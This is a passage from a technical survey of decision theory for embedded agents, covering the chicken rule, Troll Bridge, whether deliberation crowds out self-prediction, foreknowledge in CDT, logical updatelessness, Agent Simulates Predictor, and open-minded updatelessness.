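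A tiny positive probability makes the division possible, but the result can still be badly misleading. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the $5. Occasionally a fault makes it grab the $10 note and shred it, and even more rarely it takes the $10 without any fault.

| What happens | Cases in a million | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes the $5 | 999,900 | $5 |
| A fault makes it grab and shred the $10 note | 99 | $0 |
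| It takes the $10 note without a fault | 1 | $10 |

In the 100 cases where the agent takes the $10 note, its average payoff is (99 × 0 + 1 × 10)/100 = $0.10. It therefore prefers the $5 and goes on preferring it, so it rarely takes the $10 without a fault. Its beliefs match its record exactly, but something has gone wrong in most of the cases where it takes the $10, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if it chose the note on its merits. A CDT agent that understood the fault would take the $10, because the fault causes the grabbing and not the other way round.

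### Keeping every act possible

Demski's *Troll Bridge* sets out a series of remedies, starting from the chicken rule for proofs:

- **Proof:** if the agent proves that it won't do a, it does a.
- **Zero probability:** if P(a) = 0, it does a.
- **Low probability:** if P(a) is below some small number ε, it does a.
- **Random exploration:** whatever it believes, it does a with probability ε.

The proof rule and the zero-probability rule are the same if the agent gives probability zero to exactly the sentences it can refute. Setting the threshold at ε extends the idea to acts the agent has too little experience to judge. Exploration gets its randomness from outside the agent, whereas the low-probability rule relies on the agent being unable to predict when its own confidence will trigger it.

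Exploration works in the shredding example. If the agent also takes the $10 note at random in 9,900 ordinary cases, the note yields $10 in 9,901 cases out of 10,000, an average of about $9.90, so the agent then prefers it. The drawback is that the agent sometimes does things it has good reason to avoid, which could be disastrous near a cliff, though it matters little with banknotes.

The zero-probability rule has a technical weakness. Benson-Tilsen considers the rule in a framework by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which an agent has probabilities for statements about its own probabilities. The agent can know these to within any margin of error but not exactly, so it can't distinguish a probability of zero from an infinitesimal one, which is greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. The rule of taking any act with probability zero may therefore only force the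 act's probability to be infinitesimal. An infinitesimal probability is still zero when expressed as an ordinary number, so the division still fails.

Benson-Tilsen places more hope in logical uncertainty. An agent that doesn't automatically know everything that follows from its beliefs may not yet know what its own program will return, so it can give each act a positive probability without any special rule. The best-developed method of this kind is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It treats the probabilities of mathematical sentences as prices in a market, and requires that no trader with a feasible strategy can win an unlimited amount while risking only a limited one. The prices can reflect patterns among sentences long before anyone proves or refutes those sentences. But an agent that faces the same choice repeatedly will also learn the pattern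 in its own behaviour, and the probability of the acts it rejects will fall towards zero, so it still has to explore.

### Troll Bridge

All of these remedies run into the Troll Bridge problem, which gave Demski's post its name. Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to cross a bridge guarded by a troll, who blows up the bridge if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason", such as unsound logic. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 for being blown up, and 0 for wading through the stream instead.

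In the purely logical version, the troll blows up the bridge if and only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. This is the same world in which the three-step agent went wrong, and a proof-searching agent again refuses to cross. Its refusal is understandable, since it can't prove that arithmetic is consistent, but its proof that the bridge would blow up if the agent crossed is as odd as before.

An agent that can weigh risks ought to do better. Let its probabilities respect logic, so that it is certain of everything that arithmetic proves, and let it decide as follows. If P(cross) = 0, it crosses. If P(not cross) = 0, it doesn't. Otherwise it picks the act with the higher expected utility, and stays off the bridge if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses because P(cross) = 0. Let X be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10":

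1. Suppose that arithmetic proves X, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent is certain of X. If P(cross) is positive, crossing therefore has an expected utility of −10, compared with 0 for the stream, so the agent can't have crossed because crossing looked better.
3. It must have crossed because P(cross) = 0. The troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
4. So if X is provable, X is true. Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves X.

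The agent is now certain that crossing would be a disaster, so it wades through the stream. The size of the disaster makes no difference. If the explosion meant a loss of only a millionth of a unit, someone weighing the risk would cross unless the probability of an explosion exceeded 0.9999999, but this agent would refuse however unlikely it thought it was that P(cross) = 0. A program that always crosses would get the 10.

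The result doesn't depend on how the agent breaks ties. If it crosses when there is a tie, a troll who also counts a tie as a dumb reason can stop it with the same proof. Nor, according to Demski, does the agent have to know every theorem, as long as it believes the proofs it finds and eventually finds this one. (One reader doubted this, because Löb's theorem in its usual form doesn't apply to a system that can prove only finitely many things.)

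Exploration also fails if the troll counts crossing at random as crossing for a dumb reason. If the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, it crosses only when it is exploring or when P(cross) = 0, and the troll punishes it in both cases. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore again make crossing bad, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that crossing is bad. Demski claims that an exploring agent based on logical induction may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it notices the proof and stops. He omits the argument for this case, so his claim has less support here than in the other cases.

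| Agent | What it does at the bridge |
|---|---|
| Proof-searching agent | Refuses, and proves that the bridge would blow up |
| Agent with the zero-probability rule | Refuses, however small the risk or the loss |
| Exploring agent that believes proofs | Crosses only when exploring, and the troll blows it up |
| Exploring agent based on logical induction | May cross for a long time, then stops |
| Trial-and-error learner that uses no logic | Crosses if it starts out optimistic enough |

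The trial-and-error learner may also stay away, because every exploratory crossing ends badly. But no proof requires it to, and it will cross if its initial estimate of the value of crossing is high enough. A harsher troll could demand a record of successful crossings before letting anyone pass. No agent could then build up such a record, even if it reasoned correctly.

One reader thought the agent's refusal to cross was sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so has proved its own consistency, which makes it inconsistent, and the bridge blows up. Demski agreed that this reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but he compared it to chess. A player working out what a move would lead to has to leave out the thought "I'd have to be insane to play that", or she may reject a good move only because she has rejected it. Demski's objection seems right.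 The agent correctly works out what its crossing would be evidence of, given that it believes the proof, but it wrongly treats this as what crossing would cause. EDT's critics find the same mistake in the smoking lesion, and Demski calls Troll Bridge "the real smoking lesion".

Demski sees no satisfactory solution. Dropping the chicken rule brings back ordinary spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but keeping it leaves the agent vulnerable to the Troll Bridge proof. A later post, *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, considers letting the agent's beliefs follow logic only loosely, which can block the proof. The post calls this unprincipled, because an agent that improved its grasp of logic would then make worse decisions. Demski also allows that Troll Bridge may simply be too hard.

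### Can a deliberating agent predict its own choice?

Philosophers have their own reasons for doubting that an agent should assign probabilities to its options. Their slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction", goes back to a loosely Kantian idea that one can view an action as an event to predict or as a choice to make, but not both at once. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), distinguishes two versions. On the weak thesis, a deliberating agent gives none of its options probability zero or one. On the strong thesis, which Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended, it gives them no probabilities at all. Onlookers may still predict what the agent will do, and Levi lets it predict its own later choices.

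The strong thesis looks fatal to EDT, since P(S | a) has no value if P(a) has none. Rabinowicz thinks EDT could survive with conditional probabilities alone, because the probability of an act plays no part in ranking it. But conditional probabilities can bring the forbidden ones back. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the agent thinks the box is full with probability 0.9 if it one-boxes and 0.1 if it two-boxes, and also that it one-boxes with probability 0.9 if the box is full and 0.1 if it is empty. Then

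P(one-box) = 0.9 P(full) + 0.1 (1 − P(full)),

P(full) = 0.9 P(one-box) + 0.1 (1 − P(one-box)),

and the only solution is one half for each. To respect the ban, the agent would have to avoid having an opinion about how well the contents of the box indicate its choice.

### The betting arguments

Spohn and Levi both start from the idea that probabilities show up in the bets an agent will accept. A bet on A costs C and pays S if A happens, so a winner gains G = S − C. The agent's betting rate for A is the ratio C/S at which it would take either side of the bet, and this rate is its probability for A. Rabinowicz reconstructs Spohn's argument as follows:

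1. If the agent has a probability for its act A, it has a betting rate for A.
2. The agent is certain that it will do whatever has the highest expected utility.
3. If it bets on A, doing A becomes worth G more than before. It should therefore bet if G is large enough to make A its best option, and not otherwise.
4. Whether it accepts a bet thus depends on G and not on the ratio C/S, so it has no betting rate for A.
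5. It therefore has no probability for A.

Suppose A is worth 4 less than the alternative, B. The agent should accept a bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15, because the gain of 5 makes A the better option. It should decline a bet on A that costs 4 and pays 6, because the gain is only 2, even though the ratio of cost to payout is two thirds for both bets.

The second premise is the weak point. An agent that is certain it will choose rationally, and can tell which act is rational, is certain of what it will do. The weak thesis rules out such certainty, and Spohn surely didn't mean to establish the strong thesis by denying the weak one. A repaired argument requires only that the agent think it would probably do A after betting on A. The offer of a bet then changes the probability that the bet was meant to measure. But this argument applies equally to next week's choices. If it works, nobody can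 have probabilities for their future acts either, which most defenders of the thesis don't accept.

One can try to protect predictions of future acts by imagining that the agent forgets each bet as soon as it makes it. The bet then gives it no new motive. If the agent chooses the bet and the act at the same moment, there is no time to forget, and it seems more natural to treat the two as a single decision. Levi's argument does this:

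1. An option is available to the agent only if the agent isn't certain that it won't take it.
2. Suppose that A is better than B, and that the agent has a betting rate for A. Offer it a bet on A at that rate.
3. It now has four options, because it can do A or B with or without the bet. Betting and doing A is at least as good as any of the others, even if the bet costs as much as it pays.
4. The agent is therefore willing to pay the full prize for the bet, so its probability for A is one and its probability for B is zero.
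5. By the first premise, B isn't available. Only rational options are ever available, and principles of rational choice have nothing to rule out.
6. These principles should sometimes rule out an available option, so the agent can't have probabilities for its options.

The table gives the utilities in general and for an example in which A is worth 10, B is worth 6, and the bet costs 5 and pays 5.

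| Option | Utility | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bet and do A | u(A) + G | 10 |
| Don't bet, do A | u(A) | 10 |
| Bet and do B | u(B) − C | 1 |
| Don't bet, do B | u(B) | 6 |

Rabinowicz rejects the fourth step. The agent is willing to bet and do A, but it doesn't follow that it is willing to bet. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be glad to swerve and accelerate, but if he isn't sure he will swerve, he shouldn't accelerate. Likewise, an agent that is 95% sure of doing A can't gain from the bet in the example and loses 5 if it does B. The argument also implies that if A and B are equally good, each has a probability of one, which is impossible for two alternatives.

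In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), Hájek attacks the thesis more broadly. He argues that rational agents needn't be certain that they are rational, and may have evidence that they aren't. Even an agent that is certain it will choose rationally may need time to work out which option is rational, and until then it can't rule out the inferior options. An ideal reasoner who saw the answer at once would have nothing to deliberate about. This reply fits the agents in the UDT literature well, because a proof-searching agent may have a complete copy of its own decision rule and still not know what the rule will return.

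Huw Price also argues for the ban, on the grounds that an agent has no evidence about its choice from its own point of view, or that its authority over the choice overrides any evidence. Hájek replies, following James Joyce, that an agent's volition gives it better evidence than any onlooker has, so if anyone should lack an opinion, it is the onlookers. He adds that people plainly do compare the probabilities of their options. For example, a diner hesitating over the wine list knows that she is more likely to order the red than petrol.

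His most damaging point for Newcomb-like problems is that the ban on probabilities for one's own actions extends to events the agent believes are closely correlated with them. If I am sure that my twin will choose as I do, I can't have a probability for his choice without having the same one for mine. Similarly, an agent facing a near-perfect predictor could have no definite opinion about whether the box is full. Defenders can accept this consequence, but it leaves an agent with no definite opinion about the state of the world in the problems where that state matters most.

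Levi replied to Rabinowicz in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. In a passage that Hájek quotes, he grants that an agent with probabilities for its options is incoherent only on the further assumption that principles of choice must be able to rule out available options. This is a considerable retreat from a general ban on such probabilities. Price has also changed his position, and now suggests that a deliberating agent may have them so long as they don't guide its decision. Vavova, in *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016), thinks that Hájek overlooked the most plausible version of the thesis. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) holds that a decision gives an agent a view of its future based on its reasons for acting, whereas a prediction rests on evidence of what is likely.

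### What self-knowledge does to EDT and CDT

The advice of both standard theories depends on how much the agent knows about itself. The tickle defence shows how self-knowledge can help EDT. Suppose that 20% of people have the smoking lesion. It causes a craving in 80% of them, and 20% of people without the lesion also have the craving. Whether or not they have the lesion, 90% of people with the craving smoke, and 10% of people without the craving do.

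| What the agent knows about its craving | Probability of lesion if it smokes | Probability of lesion if it abstains |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42% | 8% |
| It has the craving | 50% | 50% |
| It doesn't have the craving | 6% | 6% |

EDT therefore advises against smoking only until the agent has noticed whether it has the craving. The defence depends on the lesion working only through something the agent can notice. At Troll Bridge the agent has no such sign to notice, because a consistent agent can't establish its own consistency by looking inward.

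The benefit of self-knowledge disappears if the agent also knows that it follows EDT and will therefore smoke, because abstaining then has probability zero and its expected utility is undefined. *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* suggests keeping the evaluator outside the problem, where it can use EDT's conditional probabilities to compare the agents in the population, who needn't follow EDT themselves. That makes the comparison well-defined, but it doesn't tell an EDT agent inside the problem what to do. Demski draws a different lesson from the same conflict in an argument about calibration. The tickle defence also doesn't help agents that lack self-knowledge, and Lewis wanted decision theory to advise them too.

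For CDT, the standard example is Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced. Death has an appointment with you in either Aleppo or Damascus. He has already predicted which city you will choose and is waiting there, and his predictions are extremely reliable. Let survival be worth 1 and death 0. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge* (2022), treats the predictions as perfect to simplify the sums. The probability that Death is in Aleppo is then the probability that you will go there, so

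U(Aleppo) = P(you go to Damascus),

U(Damascus) = P(you go to Aleppo).

If you are 90% sure that you will go to Aleppo, Damascus is worth 0.9 and Aleppo 0.1, so CDT recommends Damascus. If you then become 90% sure that you will go to Damascus, the values reverse and CDT recommends Aleppo. The two values are equal only when you think you are as likely to go to one city as the other. Hájek mentions accounts by Brian Skyrms and Frank Arntzenius on which deliberation consists largely of revising such probabilities, and on such an account you would settle at one half. On the strong thesis, you would have no initial probabilities to revise.

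Gallow considers this dependence on self-prediction a fault in CDT, but he thinks there is something right about it. Whichever city you go to, going to the other would have saved you. The two cities are equally bad under EDT. They are also equally bad under UDT if Death's prediction tracks your policy, unless you can toss a coin whose result Death can't foresee.

### Foreknowledge of one's own choice

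Gallow extends the question to foreknowledge, by which he means knowledge of the future that the future events themselves cause. Suppose you can have either $1 or $100, and an oracle gives you foreknowledge that you will take the $1. Gallow says you should take the $100, because the prophecy hasn't changed what you want or what each choice would get you. He compares the case to staying in bed when you have an important meeting. You may know that you will miss the meeting, but only because you know that you will stay in bed, and this is no excuse for staying there.

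Gallow argues that you could have done otherwise even if you knew you would take the $1, because something can be known without being inevitable. You could have started to deliberate and formed the intention to take the $100. As you watched yourself reach for it, you would have become more and more confident that the oracle was wrong or that you had misremembered. Deliberation can therefore defeat knowledge, and you shouldn't always hold fixed what you know.

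Reuben Stern's rival theory holds foreknowledge fixed, and Gallow shows that this causes two problems. If the oracle says that you will take the $100, the value of taking the $1 depends on what would happen in the impossible case where you took only the $1 and also took only the $100. If the oracle instead says that you will be $100 richer in ten minutes, the two options have equal value under the theory, because you end up $100 richer whichever one you are supposed to take.

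Foreknowledge can also make a prediction confirm itself. A pauper about to go into battle can spend his life savings on armour, which would raise his chance of survival from 10% to 90%. The oracle tells him that he will survive. Let keeping his savings be worth 1 and his life 10, and let p be his probability of buying the armour. If he does buy it, he survives because of it, and going without would have been worth only 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2. If he doesn't, he survives with his savings, and buying it would have been worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. So for CDT

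U(buy) = 10p + 9(1 − p) = 9 + p,

U(don't buy) = 2p + 11(1 − p) = 11 − 9p.

Buying is better if p is above one fifth, so CDT endorses whichever choice he is confident enough of making. UDT 1.0 got stuck in much the same way in the button game, which involved no oracle. This example supports Gallow's broader claim that foreknowledge creates no new difficulties for CDT, since the trouble comes from CDT's sensitivity to self-prediction and not from the oracle.

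### The ban and the chicken rule

The chicken rule and the philosophers' ban both apply only from the agent's own point of view, and both can stop applying once the agent has chosen. But the chicken rule supports only the weak thesis. It keeps the agent from being certain that it won't do something, and places no limit on intermediate probabilities. An agent that calculates conditional probabilities by division needs probabilities for its own actions, because it divides by them. The chicken rule is meant to keep these probabilities above zero so that the division is possible, but the strong thesis would remove them altogether.

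The weak thesis describes what a deliberating agent believes, or ought to believe, whereas the chicken rule changes what the agent does. If an agent applied the rule to the oracle's word as if it were a proof, it would take whichever amount the oracle said it would leave, the $100 or the $1. Gallow's chooser takes the $100 in either case, because she is willing to doubt the oracle but has no reason to defy it.

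In *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Askell considers a claim closer to the chicken rule than the ban is. She suggests that if an agent is free to choose, its act can't always be predicted, even with full information about the agent and its situation and even if it uses no randomness. The diagonal argument behind the rule gives one reason to believe this. But that argument shows only that there are limits on what a predictor can tell the agent, not that the agent must have no opinion about what it will do.

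The two restrictions are therefore different, although the chicken rule is one way of enforcing the weak thesis for beliefs that come from proofs. Troll Bridge shows that the weak thesis isn't enough, because an agent can satisfy it and still have extreme or mistaken beliefs about the consequences of its acts. The agent at the bridge gives crossing a positive probability, as the thesis requires, but is certain that it would be destroyed if it crossed.

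## How much mathematics the agent should know before choosing

UDT tells an agent not to update on what it observes, but an agent also learns by calculating. Troll Bridge showed that a proof about its own choice can lead an agent to choose badly. Learning ordinary mathematical facts can also cost it money, because some of them reveal what a predictor has done. It is much less clear what "do not update" means for these facts than for observations. Nobody knows how a coin will land before it is tossed, so an updateless agent can go back to the probabilities it had then. A digit of pi is already fixed, and the agent is ignorant of it only until it does the calculation. When it does so depends on how fast it is and how much mathematics its designers gave it.

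### Counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi

Suppose Omega replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi, asking for $100 if the digit is even and giving $10,000 to an agent that would have paid if it is odd. (The digit is in fact 8.) Let p be the probability that the agent's prior gives to an even digit. A policy of paying is then worth

10,000(1 − p) − 100p = 10,000 − 10,100p,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so paying is better if p is below about 0.99. An agent that has never worked out the digit has p = ½ and values paying at $4,950, as it would with an ordinary coin. An agent whose prior already contains the digit has p = 1 and expects only to lose $100, so it refuses. Both agents follow UDT correctly, and they may have the same values and the same observations.

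*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, a 2013 write-up of discussions at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives an argument for paying. A slow agent has to write the program for a fast one. The slow agent can't calculate the digit, so it sees paying as an even-odds bet on winning $10,000 or losing $100, and it writes a program that pays. The fast agent finds the digit's parity as obvious as 1 = 1, and it seems that it should refuse. If it does, it departs from the plan that looked best when its program was written, which is the inconsistency UDT was supposed to remove.

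Consistency is harder to accept here than with a coin. A coin that landed heads could have landed tails, and many people can accept paying for the sake of that possibility. The fast agent pays for the sake of a world in which the 10,000th digit of pi is odd, even though it can prove that no such world exists.

The workshop notes suggest that an agent should pay Omega in the mugging but still calculate the digit if someone offers it a plain bet on the parity. One policy can do both. In the plain bet, what the agent does after finding an even digit affects its winnings only if the digit is even, so an agent that doesn't know the digit still wants its later self to calculate it and use the answer. In the mugging, what the agent does after finding an even digit also determines what it would receive if the digit were odd. Logical updatelessness is the proposal that an agent should choose its policy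 using the beliefs it had before a calculation, and treat the result as an input to that policy, just as it treats an observation.

According to a comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too*, this version of the mugging is not well-defined if the agent checks the digit for itself. If the digit is odd, there is no fact about what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, because a correct check would have shown that it was odd.

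Whether this matters depends on how Omega makes its prediction. Omega might run a copy of the agent, tell it that the digit is even, and let it do the calculation. A copy that finds an odd digit then knows that it is part of a prediction. Alternatively, Omega might edit the copy's program so that the calculation always comes out even, in which case the copy can't tell itself apart from an agent that Omega is really asking. With p = ½, three policies earn these averages:

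| Policy | The copy finds the true digit | Omega edits the copy's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Always refuse | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only if the calculation contradicts Omega | $5,000 | $0 |

In the middle column, an agent does best by using what it has calculated, because the agent then never pays when the digit is even and still collects when it is odd. The mugging is a problem for updating agents only in the last column. It is also well-defined there, since Omega runs a slightly different program, but this requires the digit to come from one isolated part of the agent's code. To find out what the agent would do if 1 were an even number, Omega would have to change almost everything the agent believes about arithmetic, and the answer would depend on how Omega chose to do it.

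### Agent Simulates Predictor

Someone who refuses to pay Omega can say that the prior was formed in ignorance and no longer matters. That is harder to argue in Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem by Gary Drescher, because the agent that knows more ends up with less money. The predictor has much less computing power than the agent, so it can't run the agent's program to the end and relies on general reasoning about how the agent decides. The agent can run the predictor's program to the end before it chooses.

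The proof-searching agent with a length limit shows how this goes wrong. Let the predictor go through all proofs up to a certain length and fill the opaque box if and only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. Let the agent's own limit be so much higher that it can retrace the predictor's entire search. If the proof systems of both are sound, the agent ends up with $1,000:

1. The agent retraces the search and proves either that the box is full or that it is empty.
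2. Suppose it is full. The agent can prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000. It would take one box only if it had also found a proof that one-boxing yields at least that much. Acting on such a proof would make its conclusion false, because a full box contains only $1,000,000, so a sound system has no such proof. The agent takes both boxes.
3. Suppose the box is empty. Taking both boxes provably yields $1,000, and one-boxing yields nothing. By the same reasoning, the agent takes both boxes.
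4. The agent therefore takes both boxes in either case. The predictor, being sound, can't prove that it takes one, and leaves the opaque box empty.

If the agent's limit is low enough that the predictor can run it to the end, the agent can no longer retrace the predictor's search. But it can still prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will find this out and fill the box. It takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

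An agent with enough computing power to run the predictor knows the forecast, so it compares the two options with the contents of the box held constant, as CDT does. A weaker agent knows only that the forecast depends on its choice. Running the predictor amounts to looking inside the box. UDT treats seeing the money in a transparent box as an input, but neither UDT 1.0 nor UDT 1.1 treats a calculation as one.

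One could argue that the stronger agent is right to take both boxes. A comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* notes that in two formal models of the problem, the agent's proof system can't prove that the predictor's proof system is consistent. The comment still calls the result worrisome, because the agent's system proves that one-boxing yields $0 but doesn't prove that it yields $1,000,000. If it proved both, or neither, one could at least see that something had gone wrong.

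Another defence is that the problem is unfair, because the payoff depends on how the agent reasons. That is correct, as one can see by adding a program that works out a very distant digit of pi and takes one box if the digit is even. Suppose that it is even:

| Program | Can the predictor prove that it takes one box? | Takes | Gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes one box | Yes | one box | $1,000,000 |
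| Proof-searching agent with a low limit | Yes | one box | $1,000,000 |
| Takes one box because a distant digit is even | No | one box | $0 |
| Proof-searching agent with a high limit | No | both boxes | $1,000 |

The first and third programs make the same choice but get different amounts. The predictor still applies one rule to everybody, unlike someone who punishes the followers of a particular theory. Any predictor with limited resources will recognise some one-boxers and miss others. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, for example, can rescue only travellers whose honesty she can detect. If UDT has to exclude all such cases as unfair, it applies only to predictors at least as powerful as the agent, and few real predictors are as powerful as the people they predict.

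In *"UDT2" and "against UD+ASSA"*, Dai called Drescher's case "Gary's problem" and concluded more broadly that UDT spends too long thinking before it decides. He also described a case in which Omega spends 10¹⁰⁰ steps predicting which of several boxes the agent will choose, then puts $1 million in every box except that one. The agent has 10⁵⁰ steps more than Omega but can't see Omega's program. It needs a choice that is hard to predict, whereas Drescher's agent needs one that is easy to predict. UDT rates an agent's possible outputs, but in both cases the payoff also depends on how the agent calculates its output. Dai was not sure that the two failures have the same cause.

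### Choosing early or late

If too much thinking causes the trouble, the agent could choose its policy after thinking only briefly. Demski proposed this in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017). The agent uses its early beliefs to pick a policy, then thinks for longer and does what the policy prescribes given what it finds. Dai's UDT 2 is similar but lets the agent decide how long to think before committing. Neither method forces the agent to act in ignorance, because the policy it picks early may be to wait and calculate.

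In Agent Simulates Predictor, suppose the predictor can run the agent's program for 1,000 steps and the agent chooses its policy after 100. The agent doesn't know the prediction when it chooses. If it knows that the predictor is accurate, it expects the box to be full when its policy is to one-box, so it chooses that policy. The predictor can run all 100 steps, so it predicts this choice and fills the box. The agent may later calculate that the box is full, but by then it has already chosen a policy for that case.

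This depends heavily on the timing:

| When the agent chooses its policy | Mugging with a digit of pi | Agent Simulates Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Before it understands the problem | may pay or refuse | may take one box or both |
| After it understands the problem but before the decisive calculation | pays | takes one box, $1,000,000 |
| After the decisive calculation | refuses | takes both boxes, $1,000 |

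The designer of a thought experiment can choose a problem for which the middle row exists. If Omega's offer depends on the 10,000th digit of pi, an agent can easily understand the offer before it knows the digit. If the offer depends on the third digit, or on whether 1 is odd or even, the agent probably knew the answer before it could understand any offer. An agent in the real world also needs one policy for many problems, and it will do the calculations that decide them at different times.

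Choosing early also means relying on poor beliefs. Logical induction guarantees that an agent's probabilities eventually become good, but it guarantees almost nothing about them early on. In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski says that early beliefs would at least have to reflect how unreliable they are, so that the agent doesn't make rash commitments. Ideally, they would already allow for everything that later calculation might show, so that a policy chosen using them would respond sensibly to each result. He reports that nobody has found beliefs like this. A comment on the 2017 post suggests starting from a preliminary run of logical induction, but someone still has to decide how long that run should be.

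Demski calls his own position awkward. He still thinks an agent should be updateless about ordinary facts, but being updateless about mathematics doesn't seem to him to make sense, and he doubts that the two can be cleanly separated. Nesov's deterministic coin illustrates this doubt, since an agent that knew enough physics could in principle calculate how the coin would land.

### Chicken between two updateless agents

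Demski's other objection concerns agents that interact with each other. Suppose a driver in a game of chicken gets 0 if only the other swerves, −1 if only she swerves, and −10 if neither does. An updating driver who knows what the other will do chooses the best response. A UDT driver can exploit this by adopting the policy of never swerving, because the updating driver will see that and swerve. The UDT driver in effect moves first, even if her turn comes later.

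If both drivers are updateless, each wants to settle on a policy first, so that the other has to respond to it. Each also wants to understand how the other will respond, but it can't use what it learns about the other's policy without giving up the advantage of moving first. Demski calls this "a race to make the most uninformed decision". If both drivers settle on never swerving, they crash and get −10 each. The race also leaves each driver less time to think, even though choosing a policy is harder than choosing an act, and choosing how to choose policies is harder still.

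Two separate agents can't rely on coordinating as UDT 1.1 did with itself in the button game. Chicken has two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and the drivers' priors may not indicate which one they are in. Players normally learn this from experience or by imagining many rounds of the game, and Demski argues that even agents that reason by proofs do something similar. An agent that cooperates exactly when it can prove that the other player cooperates behaves like a player in a repeated game who cooperates until the other defects. He presents this as an intuition, not a proof. Learning from imagined rounds also has a drawback, because repeated games have a huge number of equilibria, many of them bad for everyone.

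One of Demski's readers denied that thinking more could make an agent exploitable. He argued that if a clever opponent turns himself into a madman who never swerves, because he knows that UDT swerves for madmen, then UDT should deliberately crash into him, since an agent known to do this would never meet such an opponent. The reader formalized this with an agent that takes the act with the highest payoff it can prove. Someone then asked how a human should play against this agent if it had enough computing power to simulate her. She should keep going, because the agent would prove that she does and then swerve to get −1 instead of −10. The reader accepted that he would win this way, because he could predict the agent better than it could predict itself. As in Drescher's problem, the agent loses because it can calculate what the other player does and then takes the answer as given.

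Others in the discussion doubted that there is any best way to play, because if a game has several equilibria and different players aim for different ones, the best strategy depends on who the other players are. They may well be right, and if so, the argument for UDT from its average payoff doesn't apply to games between UDT agents until someone specifies the other players.

### Revising the prior

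An agent that commits early may later think of a possibility it had not considered. Macé, Clifton and Kollin extend the theory to this case in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), out of concern that advanced AI systems might rush into commitments to get ahead of one another. A closed-minded agent sticks to its original plan, while an open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of the new possibility, then follows the policy that is best under that revised prior.

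Their main example is chicken with the payoffs above. Alice plays against a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly and moves first. If her policy is never to swerve, the predictor swerves and she gets 0. Suppose she sees the predictor keep going, and it occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and never swerve. Let c be the probability of a crazy predictor under her revised prior. A policy of never swerving is worth −10c, since she crashes only into crazy predictors, and a policy of swerving when the predictor keeps going is worth −1. She should swerve if c is above one tenth. If she treats the two types as equally likely, never swerving is worth −5, so she swerves.

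This differs from updating, because an agent that updated would see the predictor keep going, compare only −1 with −10, and swerve whatever c was. If Alice's revised prior made c equal to 0.05, never swerving would be worth −0.5, so she would keep going even though a crash was now certain.

An open-minded agent can be manipulated. A sane predictor who knows that Alice will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors can keep going just to put the idea into her head, and she then gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues prove that, in general, no agent can both follow the best policy by its revised prior and be immune to such manipulation. They prefer the manipulable version. By Alice's revised prior, immunity would lower her average payoff by four units, because she would crash into every crazy predictor she met.

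The proposal doesn't settle counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. Macé and colleagues explicitly set logical uncertainty aside, and an agent that has always known the digit must be even or odd doesn't discover a new possibility when it learns which it is.

Demski defends a broader version in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), starting from a repeated mugging. Omega comes back every week to ask for money, saying that it is still using the result of the first coin toss. Each result still has a probability of one half under the agent's prior, so the case for paying is as good as it was the first time. At $100 a week, the agent loses $5,200 in a year, while the policy's expected value under its prior is 52 × $4,950 = $257,400. Paying once may seem noble, but an agent that pays for the rest of its life because of one toss seems incapable of learning.

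LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, describes the aim as allowing some changes in the agent's probabilities without fully updating on the evidence. It is hard to say which changes to allow. An agent that revises its prior as soon as it learns the result of the toss is an ordinary updating agent and never pays Omega, while one that never revises its prior pays every week.

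### Learning which commitments are worth making

*UDT1.01* starts from the question of where UDT 1.1 gets the enormous prior it needs. UDT 1.1 includes this information in the problem statement without explaining how the agent got it. But someone has to find out how well the predictors in a given world predict, and which commitments bring rewards and which only lock in stupid decisions.

The post would have the agent learn these things. Its standard comes from learning theory and requires the agent to eventually do well in every environment of a certain class. No agent can meet this standard for every environment that responds to policies, but for a narrower class one can look for an algorithm that improves its policy step by step, like UDT 1.0, and settles for a policy that no small change would improve. This gives up on perfect coordination between the agent's different situations. An agent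 that learns its environment may seem to be updating after all, but the post argues that this objection seems strong only because nobody has said what the prior in UDT 1.1 contains. The overview page for *UDT1.01* promises an algorithm in the eighth of ten posts but lists only the first five, so it is too early to judge whether the approach works.

### Dai's doubts

Dai has become less confident in the theory. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), he wrote that he was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". He listed seven problems that he had been trying to solve before he mostly stopped working on decision theory. One is that the race to commit extends to the order in which agents reason, and the most obvious form of logical updatelessness may not work there. Others mainly concern humans, who don't meet UDT's assumptions that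 an agent can read its own source code and cares no more about itself than about its copies.

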